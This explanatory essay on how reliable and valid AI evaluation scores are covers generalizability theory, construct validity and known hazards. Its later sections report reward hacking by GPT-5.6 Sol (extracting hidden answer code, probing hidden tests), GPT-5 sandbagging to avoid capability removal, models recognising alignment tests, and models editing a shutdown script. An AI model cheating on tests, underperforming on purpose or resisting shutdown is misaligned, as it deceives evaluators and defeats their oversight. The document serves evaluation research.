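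METR's best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This affects whether the conclusion extends to later models, because good safeguards might also protect against the next model, while limited capability gives no protection once a more capable model arrives.

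The reviewers could also ask whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one, and they were not confident that the methods would have. They also saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They did not need a new run to reach these judgments, and a rerun that matched Anthropic's scores would not have led to them.

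A reviewer who works only from a report can't discover what the original evaluators missed. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and identified three. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic came across that set while preparing raw records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

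Readers also need to know the terms of each review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review or to redact it. It made no redactions, and METR states that the company's feedback changed only minor wording and some details of method, not the conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers can't tell whether a developer with a veto has blocked less favourable ones.

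More access can also change an evaluator's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were redacted. Readers therefore have to take part of the argument on trust, although METR had far more information than in October.

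## Calculating how far a score generalises

Suppose a model's score typically moves by three points when the prompt changes and by two when the grader changes. These shifts hardly matter if competing models are twenty points apart, but if the gap is only four points, the ranking may depend on which prompt and grader the evaluator happened to pick. Generalizability theory makes this comparison exact by giving each source of variation its own term in a formula. The formula predicts how much each term would shrink with more prompts, graders or items.

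Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), mainly for tests of people. Classical test theory had split a score into a true value and a single error. Generalizability theory differs mainly in splitting that error by source, according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from NCME, an American association of testing specialists.

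In generalisability theory, the evaluator first names the object of measurement, here the model, and the facets over which the claim should hold, such as prompts, graders and items. The model's universe score is its average score over every combination of these facets within the range the claim covers. Nobody can observe that average, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample. Because the universe score is an average, the theory suits claims about rates and rankings, but not claims that a model can do a task, which need only one valid success.

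### Main effects and interactions

Suppose two models repair faults under two prompts, with these scores:

| | Curt prompt | Front desk's complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 62 | 64 | 63 |
| Average | 66 | 62 | 64 |

A's score of 70 with the curt prompt is the sum of four parts: the overall average of 64, 1 point because A is better than average, 2 points because the curt prompt is easier than average, and an interaction of 3 points. The interaction means that A does better with the curt prompt than we would predict from A's general level and the prompt's general easiness. Of the other three cells, one has an interaction of +3 points and two have an interaction of −3.

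An easy prompt raises both models' scores without changing the gap between them. An interaction between model and prompt changes the gap, and here it reverses the order of the models.

With more models and prompts, the evaluator can estimate a variance for each kind of part, known as a variance component. For models it is

model variance = (MS for models − MS for interactions)/number of prompts,

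where MS, the mean square, is the sum of the squared effects over all cells divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of effects free to vary). In the table, the mean square is 4 × 1² = 4 for models and 4 × 3² = 36 for interactions, each with one degree of freedom. The estimate is (4 − 36)/2 = −16. A variance can't be negative, so evaluators usually set such an estimate to zero. The two models' averages are closer together than the interactions alone would lead one to expect, so the table gives no evidence that either model is better in general.

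### Ranking models

A larger set of runs, with more models and several graders, might give the following components. The numbers are hypothetical and in squared percentage points.

| Component | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | Universe scores have a standard deviation of 4 points |
| Model by prompt | 9 | A prompt typically helps or hurts a particular model by 3 points |
| Model by grader | 4 | A grader typically favours or penalises a particular model by 2 points |
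| Model by item, with residual | 1,500 per item | Models succeed on different faults, partly by chance |

The last number is large because a single result is either 0 or 100. Averaging over 500 items reduces its contribution to 1,500/500 = 3.

The generalizability coefficient for ranking models is the share of the variance between observed scores that comes from real differences between models:

coefficient = V(model)/(V(model) + V(model by prompt)/n_p + V(model by grader)/n_g + V(model by item)/n_i),

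where V is a variance and n_p, n_g and n_i are the numbers of prompts, graders and items.

| Prompts | Graders | Items | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 9 + 4 + 0.75 = 13.75 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2 | 500 | 1.8 + 2 + 3 = 6.8 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 1,000 | 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4 | 0.80 |

Quadrupling the number of items barely raises the coefficient, and even an infinite number would raise it only to 16/29, or 0.55. Adding four prompts and one grader raises it far more.

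Using five prompts and two graders also need not take more runs. The evaluator can assign each fault one of the prompts and one of the graders, using the same balanced rotation for every model, so that 500 faults still take 500 runs per model. This extends the rotation of graders that Zhu and colleagues tested. But each prompt would be used on different faults, so a comparison between prompts would mix their effects with differences in the faults' difficulty. A rotation therefore suits the final run better than a pilot. Running every fault under every prompt would take 2,500 runs per model and, with both graders scoring every run, could raise the coefficient to at most 0.80.

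If two evaluations each draw their own prompt, grader and items, a coefficient of 0.50 means their scores should correlate at about 0.50. If scores are normally distributed, an evaluation with this coefficient ranks two randomly chosen models in the right order 75% of the time. This rises to 82% for a coefficient of 0.70 and 85% for 0.80.

### Reporting a level

To report that a model repairs 62% of faults, the evaluator also has to count the effects that all models share. A lenient grader doesn't disturb a ranking if it adds five points to every model, but it makes every reported level five points too high. Suppose the variance is 4 between prompts, 9 between graders and 800 per item between easy and hard faults, and that the remaining interactions are negligible. The coefficient for levels, called the index of dependability or Φ, includes these in the error:

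Φ = V(model)/(V(model) + error for ranking + V(prompt)/n_p + V(grader)/n_g + V(item)/n_i).

Φ can never be higher than the ranking coefficient. With one prompt, one grader and 500 items, the error is 16 + 4 + 9 + 1.6 = 30.6, so Φ is 16/46.6, or 0.34, and the ranking coefficient is 0.50. With five prompts and two graders, Φ is 0.54 and the ranking coefficient is 0.70.

Φ depends on how much the other models differ, which is irrelevant to a hotel chain that needs a model to repair at least 55% of its faults. The chain should instead use the standard error, which is the square root of the error variance. For one prompt and one grader, the standard error is 5.5 points, and the 95% interval around the score of 62% runs from about 51% to 73%. An interval based only on the spread among items would run from 58% to 66%.

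There is a similar figure for comparisons. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates the smallest difference between two models that an evaluation can detect, which is about

1.96 × √(2 × error variance for ranking).

In the example, the smallest detectable difference is 11 points with one prompt and one grader, and 7 points with five prompts and two graders. Anand applied the formula to benchmarks where a language model grades answers from 0 to 5. With the usual number of items, the smallest detectable differences were 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median improvement in a sample of published papers was 0.28 points.

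### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if the options tested are a sample from a larger set that the claim covers. It is fixed if the claim covers only the options tested. If a company will always use the one prompt that the evaluator tested, the way each model responds to that prompt is part of what the company wants to know, so the 9 for model by prompt counts as signal instead of error. The same data then give a coefficient of (16 + 9)/(16 + 9 + 4 + 3) = 0.78 instead of 0.50, because the claim is narrower. In NCME's example of an essay test with three questions and two raters, fixing the questions raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88.

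The same choice arises with harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to public results from 22 benchmarks for agents. On the nine benchmarks of one leaderboard, the coefficients were between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited similar tasks would have raised the coefficients for models by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the increase would have been from 0.148 to 0.153.

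The order of that leaderboard is therefore mostly reliable for a buyer choosing among its systems, but often not for a researcher comparing the models themselves. The exact coefficients for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how far two harnesses would agree on the order of the models, which for Online-Mind2Web was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

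Items can also be treated as fixed, which gives what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, or as random, which gives generalized accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) compared ways of estimating both, using 22 models and three benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the model that did better on those questions might not do better on new ones.

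For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. This method gave narrower intervals than a simple average, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In the set about a table of penguins, some questions were much harder than others but the results on each question were fairly consistent, so adding questions would help most. In the set about logical fallacies, the questions were closer in difficulty but the results on each were less consistent, so repeated runs would help more than they would with the penguin set. Neither kind of accuracy extends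 to other prompts or graders.

### Choosing the design from a pilot

Evaluators rarely know the variance components in advance, so they estimate them in a pilot, called a generalizability study. They then put the estimates into the formulas to compare possible designs for the main test. This comparison is called a decision study.

The pilot needs at least two options for every facet that the claim treats as random. With a single prompt, an evaluator can't separate a model's general skill from how well that prompt happens to suit it. NCME calls this "the problem of one". In the worked example, a pilot with one prompt would combine the variance from general skill (16) with the variance from prompt fit (9) and put the variance between models at 25. The evaluator would then report a coefficient of 0.78 as if it applied to all prompts, when the right figure is 0.50.

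A pilot works best when it tests every model with every prompt, item and grader. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Solomon Messing recommends at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeated runs. In a political ideology rating task, a $16 pilot of this kind found the same largest component as a $75 run with 13 times as many calls, for each of two scoring methods. However, the pilot's estimates were about a quarter too low with one of the methods. A small pilot is therefore better for identifying which facet needs more options than for estimating the exact size of the final error.

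Evaluators should also check that repeated calls produce new replies. Anand found that the service connecting the study to its graders had stored earlier replies, so 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned an exact copy of the previous answer. These copies would have made the graders look almost perfectly consistent.

A decision study can show how to evaluate models for much less money. Running the leaderboard's nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71 for ranking models across varied agent tasks. For a fixed number of tasks, drawing them from all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are projections from the estimated components, and they apply only to claims about agent tasks in general, so adding a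 web browsing test would not help an evaluator who cares only about code repair.

### Graders on a safety benchmark

Messing used the theory to find the sources of uncertainty in a safety score. The data were 141 replies from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give dangerous or hateful answers. Three language models each graded every reply as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions at three temperatures. Each combination was repeated eight times, for a total of 50,760 calls.

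About 44% of the variance in single verdicts came from graders disagreeing about particular replies. Rewording the instructions had little effect overall, but its effect varied between replies, which accounted for 4% of the variance. The graders considered 94% of the replies safe, and most of the variance came from the few borderline ones.

For the average safety rate over all 141 replies, differences in the graders' general strictness become the largest source, at 43.8%, and disagreements about particular replies fall to 16.7%. This is because disagreements about particular replies partly cancel in the average, while a strict grader is strict on every reply. Using three graders and three wordings would halve the standard error but require nine times as many gradings. The full set of repeats would reduce it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many.

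Using more capable graders didn't remove the disagreement. When Messing had three sets of graders judge 24 of the replies, disagreement about particular replies made up 61% of the variance among leading commercial models, 28% among open-weight models and 24% in the original mixed set. These are shares of different totals, so they don't prove that the commercial models disagreed more often, but they count against the idea that weak graders caused the disagreement.

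Messing also simulated how often an ordinary 95% interval contains the true value. It should do so 95% of the time, but with one randomly chosen setup, it did so 42% of the time with 20 items and 7% with 2,000.

In the worked example, the choice of one prompt and one grader shifts the reported level by an amount with a variance of 4 + 9 + 9 + 4 = 26, or a standard deviation of about 5 points. Adding items does not change this shift, but it narrows the ordinary interval around the shifted score, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the unshifted level.

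| Items | Width of the ordinary interval | How often it contains the true level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.4 points | 82% |
| 500 | ±4.2 points | 55% |
| 20,000 | ±0.7 points | 10% |

Messing set the simulated effects of prompt, grader and temperature to similar sizes to make each one visible, so the 7% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real benchmark. With real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, the intervals from a single grader and prompt contained the target value 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. They missed it 22% of the time, more than four times the 5% expected of a 95% interval.

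Messing applied the same method to the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better than usual during the test. Some researchers look for signs of this awareness in a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. They average the activations over prompts that announce a test, do the same for prompts that describe ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, called a probe. The model's score is how well the probe separates a new set of test-like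 texts from ordinary requests. Two studies correlated these scores with model size and found opposite trends.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, then built a probe from each of the 36 pairs, keeping the rest of the prompts identical. With one pair, the correlation between score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models was +0.94, so larger models seemed more aware of being tested. With another pair, which differed only in its description of ordinary use, the correlation was −0.82. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and both published results were within their range.

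A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the scoring texts into halves and recalculated each pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78. The prompts therefore had a repeatable effect on the trend, although they revealed little about the models.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The coefficient for a single pair of prompts was 0.018 for ranking models and 0.014 for reporting a level. Unlimited scoring texts would have raised the ranking coefficient only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would have raised it to 0.54. No number of prompts would therefore raise it to 0.80 given the differences between models that Noël measured, although about nine would be enough if models really differed as much as the published scores imply.

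Because the 36 pairs share parts, they carry less information than 36 independent prompts. An evaluator who treated them as independent would calculate a coefficient of 0.63 for the full design, instead of the correct 0.26.

Noël then added a facet for choices that the published methods left open, such as which layers of the network to include and how to encode line breaks. Differences among twelve versions, each consistent with a published description, accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest component. Another team could therefore follow the same description and get a very different score.

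The model's share was low partly because these four models scored almost the same once Noël averaged over prompts. The share was higher in two other model families, about 3% for Qwen3 and 13% for OLMo-2, and the ranking coefficient for OLMo-2 reached 0.26. In all three families, the interaction between model and prompt was larger than the differences between models. This pattern is better supported than the exact percentages.

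### Why prompts mattered in one study and not the other

Messing found that prompt wording contributed little, whereas Noël found that it could determine the conclusion. Their findings differ mainly because they measured different objects. In Messing's safety analysis, the objects are the replies and the prompts are instructions to the graders, so the analysis has no component for how a chatbot's standing changes when its own prompt changes. Anand makes this objection, arguing that Messing's approach assesses the quality of labels instead of the systems being compared. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports a small contribution from prompts, and its objects are also individual items and observations.

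The studies also differed in how much they changed the prompts. Messing had a language model paraphrase one instruction, keeping the task and answer format the same. Noël's prompts described different situations, such as a monitored trial or a private chat with an ordinary person. The size of the change can greatly affect how much of the variance prompts explain. In Messing's test on MMLU, the set of academic questions, one of five wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the system cut off many of the replies. Messing excluded that wording, and prompts then explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and marking the unfinished replies wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

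Finally, a small share of the variance can still be large compared with the differences between models. In the worked example, the interaction between model and prompt contributes 9 of the total variance of 1,529 for a single result, or 0.6%, but it is the largest source of error when an evaluator ranks models on 500 items with one prompt. Similarly, in an analysis of Messing's MMLU data with all five wordings, the interaction between prompt and model made up 1.5% of the variance, while differences between the three models made up only 0.5%.

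To judge whether a score is a property of the model, an evaluator should compare the model-by-prompt variance component with the model component. Messing's low percentages therefore don't justify testing a model with only one prompt. Noël made this comparison, but for an unusual measurement on small open models, so an evaluator who wants to know how many prompts a coding benchmark needs would have to run a pilot on that benchmark.

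### Limits of the calculation

Few evaluations include enough models or prompts to estimate the components well. If four models' scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the variance between models runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. With 30 models, it runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate. With five prompts, the interval for the variance between prompts runs from 0.4 to 8 times the estimate. Gringras analysed five or six models and got coefficients from 0.00 to 0.58 depending on the analysis, and every interval included zero.

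The smallest detectable difference is easier to estimate because its formula leaves out the variance between models. In Anand's data, its margin of error was about 7%, compared with more than 100% for the variance between systems. When there are few models, an evaluator should report the detectable difference first and give the coefficient only with its interval.

The formulas also treat the options tested for a random facet as a random sample from the range, which they almost never are. Messing warns that paraphrases by a language model may be more alike than wordings by different people, which would make the prompt component too small. Noël chose prompts to cover varied situations, which may have made the component too large. *Knowledge without Wisdom* treats three prompting strategies as a sample of all those in common use. Wordings drawn at random from the hotel chain's old support tickets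 would be a real random sample, but only of how that chain's staff write. Graders are harder to sample because nobody has a list of all acceptable graders. The calculation also can't detect an error that every grader shares; finding one requires a check against human labels.

A coefficient applies only to the group of models that the evaluator compared. If the models in the worked example were closer in skill, with a variance between them of 4 instead of 16, the design with five prompts and two graders would have a coefficient of 0.37 instead of 0.70, even though its errors would be the same size. When Anand kept only ten leading models, the share of variance due to differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of four sets of questions. Tests also become less informative as models master them. In the standard model from educational testing, an item that an AI model gets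 right 98% of the time gives about a twelfth as much information about its ability as one it gets right 62% of the time. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter warns that a benchmark can therefore have a high coefficient overall and still be unreliable for the strongest models.

Researchers often treat a coefficient of 0.80 as acceptable, but this is only a convention. Whether an evaluation reaches it can depend on which graders are allowed. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, Anand found that no number of questions could raise the coefficient for a single grader above 0.60 when nine graders were allowed, one of them deliberately weak. When only the six current models were allowed as graders, the limit was 0.798.

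It is better to base the standard on the decision the score will inform. At a coefficient of 0.80, about one in seven pairs of models is still ranked in the wrong order. That may be acceptable to a hotel chain choosing between two coding assistants at similar prices. A regulator checking whether a model is above a danger threshold needs an interval for that model's level, which a ranking coefficient can't provide, however high it is.

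## Checking that a stable score measures the right thing

A score can remain stable across every change of prompt, harness, grader and evaluator and still be misread. If the model was trained on published repairs of the 200 faults, it may score 62% every time but repair far fewer of the hotel chain's faults, because nobody has published those repairs. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that without valid measures, even replicable results are uninformative.

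### Constructs and the evidence for them

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term "construct" for a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, that no single observation can confirm or rule out in a person. Skill at repairing code is also a construct if "skill" means something that carries over to code outside the test. A test has construct validity to the extent that the construct explains the differences in its scores.

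Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. This is enough to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat at the same news. Other correlations help distinguish the two interpretations. In the example, test scores rise with friends' ratings of tenseness, with a correlation of 0.45, as they should if the test measures anxiety. They don't rise with career aims, although they should if the test measures ambition.

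Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations a nomological network. Anyone who claims that a test measures a construct has to state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. For code repair, it might include predictions that scores fall as faults get harder, that models with high scores are also good at finding faults in code they didn't write, and that scores don't depend on whether a repair was public before training. When a prediction fails, the problem may be in the test or in the theory, and one failure can't show which.

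If coaching a pupil for a test improves their schoolwork as well as their score, the test still measures what it should. If only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of ability. A developer who trains a model on problems in the style of a benchmark is coaching it, so a higher score is good evidence of greater ability only if the model also does better on other work.

Validity is also a matter of degree. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition irrelevant to creativity. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on problems that require some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. The relevant share is therefore between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

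Few AI benchmarks come with evidence this specific. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

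The choice of items can also narrow what a benchmark measures. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam taken without a calculator uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict performance with larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for that subject. Its creators also present it as a probe of reasoning, but that broader interpretation needs further support because a model can fail an item by making an arithmetic mistake or misreading the question.

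The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies build for themselves. On the 46 papers read by two reviewers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 after correcting for chance. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general findings.

### Different methods for the same trait

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. By this standard, a score that stays steady when the prompt is paraphrased is mainly evidence of reliability.

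Their test needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree, and they should agree more than scores for different traits do, whether those come from different methods or the same one. The traits should also be related in the same pattern whichever method is used.

Data from 1934 on schoolchildren fail this test badly. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings were reliable (0.82 for courtesy), so checking only their stability would not have revealed the problem. They probably reflected a general impression of each child more than any particular virtue.

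In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to AI by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If the remaining benchmarks were labeled accurately, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When they distinguished benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

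The clearest individual case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks (the average correlation was 0.15 higher, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. When a company presents a higher BBQ score as a reduction in bias, the improvement may therefore be in reasoning instead.

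Strong models tend to do well on everything, which raises the correlations between all capability benchmarks. The analysis doesn't remove this general factor, so a high correlation between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks doesn't show that they measure the same ability. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks is also hard to interpret, because "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours. But the method can be used to identify a distinct concept. A test of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) agreed far better with other over-refusal tests than with any capability benchmark.

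### Six hazards

Comparing benchmarks requires many models, but an evaluator with only one model can still check for known sources of distortion. OpenAI asks evaluators to explain in every report how they checked for them, and to review samples each time they run an assessment.

| Hazard | Usual effect on a capability score | How it shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination: the model has already met the answers | Raises it | The model knows details that the prompt omits | Test on new, unpublished items |
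| Broken tasks | Either | No model passes, or an empty answer does | Grade a known good answer and an empty one on every task |
| Refusals | Lowers it | The model declines the task | Count them, and retest with a version that refuses less |
| Reward hacking: getting credit by a shortcut | Raises it | Transcripts show a pass without the intended work | Read the transcripts of successes |
| Recognising the test | Either | The model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | Make the test more realistic and compare behaviour |
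| Deliberate underperformance | Lowers it | The score falls when a high score has a cost | Remove the cost, and use elicitation methods that have recovered hidden abilities in test models |

To check for contamination, the hotel evaluator could write 200 new faults. Suppose the model repairs 62% of the old ones and 48% of the new ones. The gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new faults might be harder. Running an older model, trained before anyone published the old faults, would help to show whether they are. If it does equally well on both sets, their difficulty is probably similar and contamination becomes the better explanation.

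Bean and colleagues also recommend keeping some items private for later tests and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes a benchmark's files easy to recognise in training data. Neither measure helps if an agent can look up the answers during the test. For example, a code repository may contain its history, including the official fix, which makes the task broken as well as contaminated.

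How to count refusals depends on the claim. Suppose the model refuses 20 of the 200 faults because they resemble hacking, and repairs 124 of the rest. A buyer will meet the same refusals, so they should count as failures, which gives a rate of 62%. For a claim about what the model can do, the refused tasks are missing data. The rate could be anywhere from 62%, if the model would have failed all 20, to 72%, if it would have repaired them all. For cyber tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the British and American government institutes a version with fewer refusals, which reduces this uncertainty.

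### When successes come from cheating

Counting reward hacks as successes can more than double a headline result. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours at a 50% success rate. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, and disallowing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

In a worse case, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

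| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments shows how the model would have performed without the loopholes. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

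A loophole in a task stays open however the prompt is worded, so testing more prompt variants would not have solved this problem. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but that requires finding it first. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, suspicious runs are flagged by language models, keyword searches and staff, and several people then review the flagged runs before changing any scores.

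The transcripts of cheating are valid evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploits a test when it has the chance, though they are little help in judging how well it can write software. METR thinks the prompt and task wording can affect how often it cheats, so a claim about the rate has to specify both.

### When the model recognises the test

A model might also do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, creates situations in which a high score would have a bad consequence for the model, such as losing the ability being tested. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal.

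GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that never underperformed in this set of tasks. In its system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of the tests and scored 99.6% in a third, which gave it a reason to score below 50%.

However, in 52% of the samples from the third test, reviewers found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. In some samples, the model explicitly called it a test of sandbagging or deception. Reviewers found signs this strong in 0% of the samples from the version with no reason to underperform, so the incentive seems to have revealed the purpose of the test.

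This leaves two explanations for the high scores. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to underperform, or it may avoid doing so when it recognises the test. The 99.6% accuracy is weak evidence for the first explanation, because even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, accuracy on those samples would still have been about 99%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so those samples may not show how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real.

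It is also hard to measure whether a model believes it is being tested. OpenAI found that, late in one training process, models' reasoning about their situation became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Rates of stated awareness also vary between reports. Forkast gives Apollo's figures as 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-5.5, while the system card gives 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's tests. Unless the tests and checkpoints match, a fall from 43% to 16% is weak evidence that the newer model is less aware. Ivanov notes that Apollo also could not properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because of the model's strong awareness.

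Evaluators can make a test more realistic by building it from real work. They can then mix its transcripts with those from real work and ask the model to tell them apart. If the model does no better than chance, it is less likely that it behaved as it did because it recognised the test. A result that shows little misbehaviour may still need further checks. METR was partly reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since training might have taught them to evade detection.

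### Control conditions

A control condition removes what the test is supposed to measure and keeps everything else the same. If the score stays high, something else is producing it.

The simplest control is to submit an answer that ignores the question. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same fixed text for every question and got a win rate of 86.5%. A high win rate can therefore occur without a single useful answer. They had designed the text to confuse the grader, however, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chatbots' scores are inflated. An evaluator should also try a plain fixed answer, such as "I don't know", to test how the grader behaves when nobody is trying to fool it.

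A second control is to give the model only the answer options, without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models and three multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. The models may have memorised the tests, but a capable model can also sometimes work out the question from the options. Either way, part of the ordinary score doesn't depend on reading the question.

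For propensities, the evaluator can remove the supposed cause of the behaviour and repeat the test. Suppose a model lies in 30% of runs in which telling the truth would get it replaced. If it still lies in 28% of runs without that threat, the threat explains little of the lying. If the rate falls to 1%, the threat probably matters, provided that nothing else in the prompt changed.

### Why models interfered with a shutdown

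A dispute over a shutdown experiment shows how hard it can be to change only one thing. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models edited the shutdown script so they could continue. In 2025 Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Many readers took this as a sign of a self-preservation drive.

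Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The prompt told the model to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, without giving either instruction priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the two researchers stated that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

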